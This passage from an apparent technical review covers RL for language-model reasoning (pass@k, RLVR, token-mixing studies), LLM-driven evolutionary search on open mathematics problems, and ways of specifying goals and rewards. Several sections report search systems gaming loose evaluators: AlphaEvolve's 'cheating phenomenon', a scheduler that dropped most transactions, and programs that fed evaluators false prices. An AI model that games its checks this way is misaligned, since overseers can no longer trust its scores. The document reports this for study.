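where $C$ measures how often the neighbours of a type are linked to each other, and $L$ is the average number of links between two types. It favours reasoning with closely connected parts and short paths between them. Qwen3-4B, a small model that already reasoned at length, averaged 64.5% on four mathematics benchmarks before training, 72.2% after training on this reward, and 71.7% after training on correct answers.

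This result only partly answers the complaint. The map supplies a detailed signal without a verifier. But if a reward with no information about which answers are right works as well as one that has it, much of this model's improvement can't have come from learning which answers are right. That suggests training brought out an ability the model already had.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

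The dispute depends largely on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Suppose a test has two problems and a base model solves each 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@256 is almost 100%. After RL, it solves one problem 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises to 45%, and its pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve only one of the two problems.

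Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base or instruction-tuned models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL models did better at small $k$, but the models they were trained from overtook them as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

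Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but does not give it new ones. They found that the base model solved nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the RL model solved. They also measured how likely the base model was to write the RL model's responses, though on only two problems, and found that these responses resembled those it was already most likely to write.

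A model given 256 attempts at a problem can sometimes guess the answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of unit tests by guessing.

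The loss of coverage makes sense because RLVR maximises the average success of single attempts, so a rare second method that works on a few unusual problems adds almost nothing to the score. By contrast, a model trained to imitate the reasoning of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model at every value of $k$, because DeepSeek-R1 could supply solutions that the trained model wouldn't have found on its own.

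Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that greater reliability can itself amount to a new ability. Suppose a problem has five steps, and a model gets each right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5$, or 0.24%. If training raises its success rate on each step to 70%, that probability rises to $0.7^5$, or 16.8%. The model can now sometimes solve a problem that had seemed out of reach, though it already had some skill at every step.

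To test this, they invented four small algebraic systems, disguised as things like knitting patterns and a Rubik's Cube, so that a model couldn't have memorised the answers. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. After training, the models could solve some chains that they had previously failed on every attempt. The success rate on a chain correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some skills got worse, including some single operations, because training optimises only average performance.

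Whether this contradicts Yue and colleagues depends on how many attempts a fair test allows. At 0.24% per attempt, the untrained model has about a 27% chance of solving the five-step problem at least once in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024. By a strict pass@k standard, it already had the ability. With ten steps, training raises the chance of success per attempt from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 35, and it is harder to argue that the untrained model could solve the problem. Wang and colleagues accept that RLVR may add no new knowledge.

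RLVR learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so it can't directly learn from problems just beyond a model's reach. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) add a little outside help with such problems. They let the model attempt each training problem 256 times, then pick 10 problems that it solves only after many attempts and 10 that it narrowly fails to solve. A teacher writes structured solutions to these, and the model is trained to imitate them. They then run ordinary GRPO on problems suited to the model's current level, and repeat the cycle three times.

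RLVR with the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, averaged across five models and three benchmarks, while RLVR without it lowered pass@256 by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the starting models failed on 538 problems, and the models trained with the curriculum solved 226 of these. But 350 problems were unsolved after training, so the trained models must also have failed on 38 that the starting models had solved. Some of the gains and losses are probably luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 300 attempts will sometimes miss it in 256.

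The curriculum didn't always do better than ordinary RLVR, which had a higher pass@256 with Qwen3-8B on two of the three benchmarks. Because a teacher supplied part of the reasoning, the curriculum's results don't show that RL found new solutions by itself. They fit Yue and colleagues' finding that imitation can bring in new solutions, and suggest that RL can build on a small number of them.

### Borrowing a few tokens

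In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues looked at where in an answer the improvement from RL comes from. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each. RL raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%. RL also changed how the model wrote. It nearly always began with "Alright, I have this problem" and used "Wait" 5.7 times per response, up from 0.3.

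The researchers then built a hybrid of the two models. At each step, the program compares both models' most probable next tokens given the text so far. If they are the same, the base model picks the next token with its usual randomness. If they differ, the hybrid uses the RL model's token. The tokens differed at about 4% of positions. The hybrid's pass@1 was 18.44%, which recovers 90.5% of the RL model's improvement over the base model (95% confidence interval 77.0% to 108.6%).

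To find out which of these tokens mattered, Zhang and colleagues tried simpler changes to the base model:

| Method | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00 | 30.00 |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23 | 35.00 |
| The same, with its own most probable token wherever the models disagree | 14.74 | 36.67 |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.48 | 20.83 |
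| Hybrid | 18.44 | 43.33 |
| RL model | 19.32 | 40.00 |

Starting a response with "Alright" recovers 35% of the improvement, presumably because that word often precedes careful reasoning in the text the base model learned from. The RL model's later choices, mostly ordinary words, add another 5.2 points. In a sample of successful responses, openings and pauses such as "Wait" made up less than 3% of the tokens borrowed from the RL model. Adding "Wait" by rule reduced accuracy, which suggests that RL taught the model when a check is useful, not just to write the word.

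Another possibility was that RL only makes a model's likely responses more likely. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a sampling method that does the same to the base model's probabilities for whole responses. It recovered between 18% and 27% of RL's improvement for three models on an easier benchmark, but gave no consistent improvement on AIME. However, more of its AIME responses ended without an answer, so a longer limit on response length might have helped.

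The hybrid's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so four per cent still amounts to around 250 borrowed tokens per response. Each borrowed token also affects what the base model writes next. The hybrid's responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's and almost as long as the RL model's.

With 256 attempts, the RL model no longer had an advantage, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. It solved 61.4% of the problems and the base model solved 61.6%, but the hybrid solved 67.5%. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole response, with the odds set to match the hybrid's pass@1, gave only 61.45%. The hybrid's advantage over the RL model is statistically significant, but its advantage over the base model could be chance (95% confidence interval: −0.33 to 10.71 points). The hybrid also runs both models at every step, so it uses more computation than either model alone for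 the same number of attempts.

The RL model's own coverage understates the value of what it learned. Its token choices helped the base model solve a wider range of problems than the RL model solved alone, and the base model kept much of its variety. Zhang and colleagues note that this doesn't prove RL created solutions the base model could never have written.

### What small models can settle

These experiments can refute general claims. Yue and colleagues found enough counterexamples to show that RLVR doesn't automatically widen the range of problems a model can solve, and the hybrid is evidence that a model can gain accuracy from RL without the full loss of variety. The experiments are weaker evidence about the largest systems. Zhang and colleagues used the model after 460 training steps, and the models trained on algebraic systems had only 100, while R1-Zero had 10,400 steps and more than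 150 times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B.

A longer training run could have a different effect, not just a larger one. Once a model reliably solves five-step problems, it will sometimes solve ten-step problems and be rewarded for them. If developers keep adding harder problems, such gains could build on one another, as AlphaGo Zero's did. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for longer would eventually overtake the base model. They also suggest that agents might learn more from repeated interaction with an environment. An error message or experimental result can contain information that the base model never had, whereas a model working alone on a competition problem has only its own text to learn from.

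Another drawback of competition problems is that their solutions often appear online, so a base model may have read them. Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 AIME problems from their RL data, but the base model may still have seen them earlier. A better test would use new problems whose answers are hard to guess, and compare the pass@k curves of a large base model and several versions of it saved during a long RL run.

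## How do programs search for solutions to open problems?

A program searching for a solution to an open problem needs only one right answer, however bad its other attempts are, whereas a language model that answers students' questions has to be right most of the time. Something still has to pick out the successful attempt, so this kind of search suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

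*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) defines a discovery as any candidate that scores higher than the best one known. Nobody needs the policy after a discovery, so it doesn't have to be able to find the solution again or do anything else.

### From a game to a pool of programs

DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search for faster matrix multiplication as a game. The schoolbook way to multiply two 2×2 matrices uses eight multiplications of numbers, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that uses seven. His method also works on larger matrices split repeatedly into blocks, so the saving grows with size. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026), the game's state is a three-dimensional table of numbers that encodes the products still needed, each move accounts for one multiplication, and the reward favours finishing in few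 moves. AlphaTensor used the same kind of tree search as AlphaZero. For 4×4 matrices in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, it found a method that uses 47 multiplications, while Strassen's method applied twice uses 49.

AlphaTensor needed a game designed for one kind of problem. FunSearch, which DeepMind presented a year later, searches for computer programs instead. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain the idea with graphs, which are sets of points with edges between some of them. To find a graph with many edges and no triangles, an ordinary search adds or removes one edge at a time. FunSearch changes the program that draws the graph:

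1. The pool starts with a few simple programs.
2. The system picks some of the better ones and shows them to a language model.
3. The model writes new versions.
4. An evaluator runs each new program and scores the object it produces.
5. High-scoring programs become the starting points for the next round.

The language model's parameters stay fixed, so progress is stored in the pool. Calling a language model takes far more computation than changing an edge, so the search can often try only a thousandth or even a millionth as many candidates as an edge-by-edge search. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that it can still do well because many good mathematical objects can be described by short programs, while most of the messy, mediocre objects that trap an edge-by-edge search cannot.

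FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points with no three in a line, chosen from a grid where each coordinate has three possible values. FunSearch found one with 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. A larger example doesn't settle how large a cap set can get, so Chen and Jiang overstate the result when they write that FunSearch solved the cap set problem. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes it more accurately as an improvement on the best known bounds.

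AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, can rewrite files of several hundred lines, whereas FunSearch changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines. It also needs thousands of samples from the language model instead of millions and, unlike FunSearch, benefits from stronger models. It found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method.

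### One problem from start to finish

*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full scoring rule for the following problem. Each cell of a table with 11 rows and 21 columns holds a 0 or a 1. The goal is to find the largest number of 1s the table can hold if no choice of three rows and three columns has a 1 in all nine cells where they cross.

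Other mathematicians had already proved that the answer is at most 116, so a valid table with 116 ones would settle the question. A short program can check a table by testing all 219,450 choices of three rows and three columns. In a table with 116 ones placed at random, about 380 of those choices would break the rule on average.

The researchers used OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. Each program in the pool outputs two tables. The first must be valid, or it scores −1. If valid, it scores its number of ones, doubled if that number equals the best count so far and quadrupled if it is higher. If the best count is 115, a table with 114 ones scores 114, one with 115 scores 230, and one with 116 scores 464. The second table may break the rule, and it gets up to half a point for breaking it less often than a random table with the same number of ones. This rewards promising arrangements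 that aren't valid yet.

The search ran in phases of 100 rounds, each taking about ten minutes. It started with cheaper language models and later used a stronger model more often, because the cheaper models could design a reasonable program but had trouble with the last few 1s. It found a valid table with 116 1s, so the exact answer is 116.

Bhan and colleagues tried 51 table sizes at a cost of about $15 to $30 each. They settled three open cases and gave lower bounds for 41 more, for which they know of no earlier published lower bounds. The search reached the right number on only four of seven sizes with known answers, which suggests that some of the new bounds can still be improved.

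### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, gave AlphaEvolve 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, some of them already solved. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most.

For most problems it was given, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for a solution rather than programs that write one down. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. One call to the language model, which takes a lot of compute, can then start a search through millions of candidates that takes little. Programs that search broadly tend to do well early on, and programs that make fine adjustments do well later.

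In another mode, AlphaEvolve had to write one program that works for every size of a problem. It did this for Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In a three-dimensional grid with $p$ values per coordinate, it found sets with

$$\tfrac{1}{4}p^3 + \tfrac{7}{8}p^2 - \tfrac{1}{8}$$

points, for every prime $p$ that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For $p = 5$, this is 53 of the 125 points. The first two terms were already known, so the improvement is small, but the formula covers infinitely many cases.

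People still contributed a lot. On a related problem about Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve at first missed the best known size by a wide margin. The researchers then told it that this size was possible, but not how to reach it, and AlphaEvolve eventually did. They also report that it always did much better when an expert in the subject wrote the instructions. They think it is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to try, but probably unsuited to problems that need a deep new insight.

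The evaluator matters as much as the instructions. In a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, counting the touching pairs gives no credit for pairs that almost touch, so the researchers scored the distances between cylinders instead, which made the search faster. They also saw a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited loose evaluators. One cause was that an evaluator checked a condition at only some of the points where it has to hold. For instance, if a function must be positive everywhere and the evaluator checks 1,000 points, the search can find a function that is negative somewhere between them. AlphaEvolve also exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models used in the evaluation. This is reward hacking without any training, because selecting programs by their scores favours those that exploit flaws in the evaluator.

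### AlphaProof and the proof checker

Some solutions can be checked directly, but most mathematical claims need a proof. Lean, a formal proof language, has a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. DeepMind's AlphaProof learns by reinforcement learning against this checker. Its network proposes the next step, Lean carries it out and returns what remains to be proved, and a tree search explores the alternatives. When a proof is complete, training makes the network more likely to propose the steps it used. DeepMind obtained most of the practice problems by having a language model translate ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one, so even mistranslated problems could be useful practice.

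Because RL learns nothing when every attempt fails, AlphaProof also trains while working on a hard problem. It generates many variants, such as special cases and simpler versions, and practises on those it can solve. Each success changes the network a little, and these changes may eventually enable it to solve the original problem.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the competition. A second program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. The programs solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days for others, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six. Georgiev and colleagues note that Deep Think, a version of Google's language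 model Gemini, reached the gold-medal standard a year later.

In the Kakeya work, Deep Think turned AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional construction into an ordinary proof, and AlphaProof turned that into a Lean proof. This worked only because the proof was simple and Lean's library already contained everything it needed. The four-dimensional proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers had to check it themselves.

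### Training a model on one problem

AlphaEvolve can show a language model its earlier programs, but does not train the model on them. TTT-Discover, a test-time training (TTT) method from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, keeps training the model on its attempts at a single problem.

Ordinary RL would reward the wrong thing here. Suppose one policy scores 5 on every attempt, while another scores 9 on one attempt in ten and 0 on the rest. The first has the better average, 5 against 0.9. But anyone who can make 100 attempts and keep the best should choose the second. TTT-Discover replaces the average with an objective that gives more weight to high rewards. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) writes it, for a given starting point, as

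$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward of an attempt. As $\beta$ approaches 0, this becomes the average reward, and as $\beta$ grows, it approaches the maximum. With $\beta = 0.1$, the steady policy still wins, with 5 against 1.36. With $\beta = 1$, the risky one wins, with 6.70 against 5.

The difference shows up in which attempts training encourages. For four attempts with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the advantages are as follows, leaving out the KL penalty and using $\beta = 2$ for TTT-Discover:

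| Reward | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.34 | −0.99 |
| 1 | −0.45 | −0.94 |
| 2 | +0.45 | −0.53 |
| 3 | +1.34 | +2.46 |

GRPO encourages the second-best attempt because it beats the average, while TTT-Discover discourages everything but the best. A fixed $\beta$ didn't work well across problems. If it was too large at the start, training became unstable, and if it was too small near the end, the remaining improvements had little effect on training. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts $\beta$ for each starting point.

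TTT-Discover also reuses earlier solutions. It uses a version of AlphaGo Zero's PUCT formula to choose which one to build on, but rates each solution by the best result that came from it instead of the average. A run has 50 training steps of 512 attempts each (25,600 in total) and costs about $500 with the open model gpt-oss-120b.

One of the test problems dates from 1955, when Paul Erdős asked how evenly one can spread the differences between two groups of numbers. Divide the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two groups of $n$, and for each $k$, count the pairs, one number from each group, whose difference is $k$. The aim is to make the largest count as small as possible. Divided by $n$, this smallest peak approaches a constant that nobody knows exactly, and a good construction proves an upper bound on it. Another problem was to speed up a piece of code, called a kernel, for graphics chips. Lower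 is better for both:

| Method | Erdős bound | Kernel time on an H100 chip (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 0.380927 | 1,371 |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.380924 | not tested |
| 25,600 independent attempts | 0.380906 | 5,390 |
| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1,161 |

Simply asking the same model 25,600 times was enough to beat AlphaEvolve on the Erdős problem. This shows how much a record can depend on the model, but not that AlphaEvolve's search was useless, because AlphaEvolve used older models. Independent attempts on the kernel produced code nearly five times slower than TTT-Discover's, so search and training helped there.

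TTT-Discover fell short of AlphaEvolve on one inequality and did not significantly beat the best human on a second kernel task. The organisers of the kernel competition said the winning code used much the same strategy as the best human entry but executed it better. They also warned that the code stores some numbers at low precision, which the competition allowed but which could cause errors in real use.

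### Keeping notes instead of changing the model

*Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) kept TTT-Discover's search but replaced the training with written notes. The model regularly summarises what it has learned in two lists, one of practical lessons, such as what made programs crash, and one of ideas that improved a score. For half of the new candidates, the model also gets an instruction, usually to apply one of these ideas to the program it is changing.

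With gpt-oss-120b, the notes gave a better Erdős bound than training did (0.380862 against 0.380876). They also gave better scores on the four other mathematical problems, though some of those tests used a smaller model and another search system, ThetaEvolve. On three problems with the small model Qwen3-8B, using the notes took 83–85% less computation and 48–58% less running time, not counting the time to evaluate candidates.

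The evidence for better scores is weaker than the evidence for lower cost. Liu and colleagues copied the training scores from the original papers instead of running both methods side by side, and they used one random seed in the ThetaEvolve comparison. In their results, combining notes with training gave a worse Erdős bound than either alone, and on another problem it did worse than using neither. The two may interfere with each other, but single runs may also vary about as much as the methods differ.

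In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) train a small model to suggest changes to a program, while a large model with fixed parameters writes the code. Training only has to improve short suggestions instead of whole programs, though a good suggestion can still get a low reward if the large model implements it badly. On a task of packing irregular shapes, this method cost about 58% less than training the large model and scored 83.19, compared with 83.72 for the trained large model.

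The amount of training that helps also varies by task. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found that one or two training steps worked best on coding tasks where most attempts earn an informative score, and that further training made results worse. It used simpler RL and far fewer attempts than TTT-Discover, and it suggests that longer training may help when useful rewards are rare.

### Does evolution beat repeated attempts?

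If 25,600 independent attempts can beat AlphaEvolve's record, some of evolutionary search's success may come from the amount of computation it uses. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks. The evolutionary systems used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens to produce each new program, because the prompt included the current program and part of the pool. An independent attempt used 4,000 to 6,000. Earlier comparisons usually let both methods produce the same number of programs, so evolution got about six times as many tokens.

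With equal tokens, evolution beat independent attempts by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it won by 23–28%. The goal of that problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible, and small changes to a good arrangement keep improving it. Results with a second language model followed a similar pattern on the two mathematical tasks.

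Before these comparisons, Oved and colleagues had to remove programs that exploited flaws in the evaluator. On one task, the program had to schedule 300 database transactions to finish quickly. The winning program scored five times as high as independent attempts, but it scheduled only 3 of the 300, and the evaluator didn't check for missing transactions. Removing such programs reduced the advantage from 406% to 2%. On a task about sending data cheaply between computers, some programs gave the evaluator false prices, which it used to calculate the cost.

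These exploits distorted the results more than the unequal budgets did. With the exploits removed, evolution's average advantage was 9% when the methods were compared at the same number of programs and 7% at the same number of tokens. Unequal budgets still make comparisons unfair, but correcting them changed the results fairly little on these tasks.

Oved and colleagues also concede that their comparison favours independent attempts. They had only enough of these to match about a fifth of the evolutionary runs, and evolution was still improving at that point. A small percentage difference can also decide whether a result sets a record. On packing circles into a square, two of the systems beat independent attempts by 4%. The best known human packing scores 2.634 and the best evolved ones about 2.636, so a result 4% lower would be around 2.53, well below the record.

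In *EvoX*, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue for better search strategies. Their system changes how it chooses and modifies programs whenever progress stalls. With 100 rounds per problem, its median score on 172 programming problems was 75.5, compared with 56.2 for the best earlier open system. This is a large gain, but a round can use more computation in one system than in another. Oved and colleagues measured an average of 27,000 tokens per program for EvoX and 23,000 for OpenEvolve, a difference that seems too small to explain the whole gain.

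Rankings from a single run are also unreliable. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), EvoX ranked last of three systems on the data-transfer task when each had one run, but first when each was judged by the best of its 40 runs.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 121 recorded runs, about 30% of the lines a typical run added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but adding new structures or outside software libraries improved the score more often. The researchers then took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned their settings with a standard optimiser, using 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best score of the whole run. The language model may therefore be most useful for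 finding new structures early in a run, and a conventional optimiser could do much of the later work.

Higher scores don't always carry over to new tests, either. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the systems' programming contest solutions on hidden test cases and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while another system lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

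### Where the open problems stand

The clearest successes are constructions, where a checker can confirm every improvement. Some standard test problems may now have little room for improvement. For packing 26 circles, AlphaEvolve's first result was 2.635862, and ThetaEvolve, TTT-Discover and a later version of AlphaEvolve all reached 2.635983. If that is the best possible packing, further searches on this problem won't show which system is better.

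Most of these searches prove only one side of a bound. A valid table with 116 ones shows that 116 is possible, but no number of failed searches can show that 117 is impossible. The exact Zarankiewicz values came from combining a search with upper bounds that people had proved by other methods.

Researchers have also used language models on open problems without an evolving pool of programs. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* reports that the computer scientist Donald Knuth used Claude Opus 4.6 to find a general formula for a long-standing problem about routes through a network. Another group used Gemini Deep Think on problems in computer science and physics, and DeepMind's Aletheia produced several papers with little human help. This approach can address questions that no scoring program covers, but people have to check the argument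 unless someone translates it into a language like Lean.

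## Is an outcome easier to specify than a behaviour?

Suppose a bicycle maker's best aluminium alloy breaks at a pull of 500 megapascals, and the company wants one that withstands 600. Nobody has made such an alloy, so there is nothing to imitate. But the engineers can describe the result in one line, and a machine can check any candidate by pulling a sample until it breaks. An outcome like this is much easier to specify than the steps that lead to it. It is harder to specify everything else the company wants, such as an alloy that doesn't crack in the cold and a search that doesn't damage the laboratory.

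### The case for specifying results

Checking a solution often takes far less work than finding one. If a recipe can contain ten additives, each at one of ten levels, there are ten billion recipes, and the same pulling test works for all of them. The engineers don't need to know which recipe will pass, or why.

A judge can also be easier to train than a policy, as in Swamy's summarisation test. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) adds that this narrows RL's search to policies that are best under some simple judge, instead of every policy the network could represent. But a good judge isn't always simple. Swamy's thesis contrasts Go, where the result is obvious, with robotics and language, where a system first has to perceive what happened and users' preferences are subtle.

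Showing a behaviour is sometimes easier than specifying an outcome. A technician can demonstrate in a minute how to polish a metal sample but might struggle to define a well-polished surface in numbers. The demonstration also includes habits the technician wouldn't think to mention, such as switching off the machine afterwards.

### Seven ways to say what you want

The bicycle maker could describe its aim in several ways, which leave different amounts to the system:

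| Method | What the person supplies | What is left to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Recordings of a metallurgist at work | Applying the same steps to similar cases |
| Preferences | Many choices between two alloys | Working out what the preferred alloys have in common, then finding better ones |
| Numerical reward | A formula, such as strength minus a charge for cost | The recipe, and any trade-off the formula allows |
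| Target state | A description of the finished alloy | The recipe, and everything the description omits |
| Logical formula | Conditions over time, such as "never exceed 700°C, and test before reporting" | Any course of action that meets the conditions |
| Test suite | Pulling, bending and corrosion tests, with pass marks | Any alloy that passes, even if it fails in untested conditions |
| Instruction judged by a model | "Find a stronger alloy for bicycle frames" | The recipe, and the meaning of "stronger", which the judge decides |

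Stating a preference takes little effort, but each choice may contain very little information. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats a choice as a one-bit message and shows that it can reveal almost nothing about what the rater would want after careful thought. Suppose a distracted rater picks the better of two equally plausible alloys 55% of the time. Each choice then carries about 0.007 bits about which alloy is better, so even a better training method would need well over 100 choices to get one bit of information.

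Logical formulas are useful when the order of events matters. Engineers can turn some of them into a reward machine, a small program that tracks which stages the system has completed and sets the reward accordingly. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), a system receives a reward of 1 for taking gold to a market and 1.1 for platinum, but nothing if it completes the steps in the wrong order or steps on a trap. An ordinary reward machine always gives the same reward for the same sequence of events, so it can't describe noisy measurements, such as the strengths of several samples of one alloy. The paper extends reward machines to cover these.

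The wording of a goal can also affect how easy it is to pursue. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that "eat out less" and "cook at home more" mean roughly the same thing, but the second is a better starting point for a plan. They also discuss rewards for progress. A runner who earns a bonus for each improvement, with no penalty for getting slower, can collect more bonuses by repeatedly slowing down and improving again. To guarantee that such bonuses don't change which behaviour is best, a designer must also penalise lost progress.

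### Can non-experts write goals and rewards?

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested the common assumption that people find target states easier to specify than rewards. Its main studies had 30 participants, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course. Fifteen wrote specifications, and the other fifteen predicted behaviour from specifications. Each participant worked on three simulated tasks: a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a battery-powered car that had to carry a passenger and recharge. Each task had about six or seven true-or-false facts and four or five actions.

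The writers watched a video and tried to specify an objective that would reproduce it. For a goal, they listed the facts that should be true at the end. For a reward, they filled in a table of scores for taking each action while each fact was true, and the researchers computed the best behaviour under those scores. Rani and colleagues also ran two follow-up studies:

| Study | Participants | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
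|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Videos that showed when facts became false | 5 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Suitcase task only, with scores for facts instead of fact-action pairs | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Participants often listed a fact that was true only partway through, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot had put it down by the end. This made the goal impossible to achieve. A reward can include such facts because it can give points for intermediate steps. Once the videos showed clearly when facts stopped being true, the two methods did about equally well.

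In the prediction study, participants chose which of three videos matched a specification. They were right 93.3% of the time with goals and 91.1% with rewards. But people much preferred goals. In the main writing study, 86.7% found goals easier, and writing a reward took about 80% longer than writing a goal. The average workload rating was 9.4 out of 20 for goals and 12.7 for rewards.

Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Nothing in the tasks happened by chance, and participants could go through all the facts one by one, which made it much easier to think of what mattered. They also had a video of the desired behaviour, whereas the bicycle maker has only an aim. The study is good evidence that non-experts can write rewards for small tasks, but it is only limited evidence about large ones.

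Even experts can specify an outcome incorrectly. Rani and colleagues give a general rule for turning a goal into a reward: the system receives a fixed amount for each goal fact that is true when it ends the task. Suppose one of two goal facts is already true, the other would take ten more steps, and the discount factor is 0.9. Stopping now gives a reward of 1, while finishing gives $2 \times 0.9^{10} = 0.70$, so the system gets more reward by stopping with half the job done.

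### Can one number express every goal?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined this for the standard kind of reward, a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state.

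They proved that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward. A version of one of their examples can arise in the alloy laboratory. Suppose a robot must test each alloy twice on different machines, A and B, so that a faulty machine can't spoil both results. The state records only whether the first or second test is next. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards for the machine used in each test, then

$$\underbrace{[r_1(A) + \gamma r_2(B)]}_{AB} + \underbrace{[r_1(B) + \gamma r_2(A)]}_{BA} = \underbrace{[r_1(A) + \gamma r_2(A)]}_{AA} + \underbrace{[r_1(B) + \gamma r_2(B)]}_{BB}$$

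The scores of the two acceptable sequences, AB and BA, add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, AA and BB, so AB and BA can't both score higher than AA and BB. A reward could favour AB alone, but it would rule out BA, which is just as good. The engineer can solve this by having the state also record which machine the robot used first, and then rewarding the robot for using the other one.

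Abel and colleagues also generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. In nearly all their settings, some of these sets had no suitable reward, and suitable rewards became rarer as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward efficiently or reports that none exists. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer may need to know exactly where the system will operate.

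Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when the hypothesis holds. They start with preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
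- **Transitivity:** someone who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** mixing both options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which one the person prefers.
- **Continuity:** if Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

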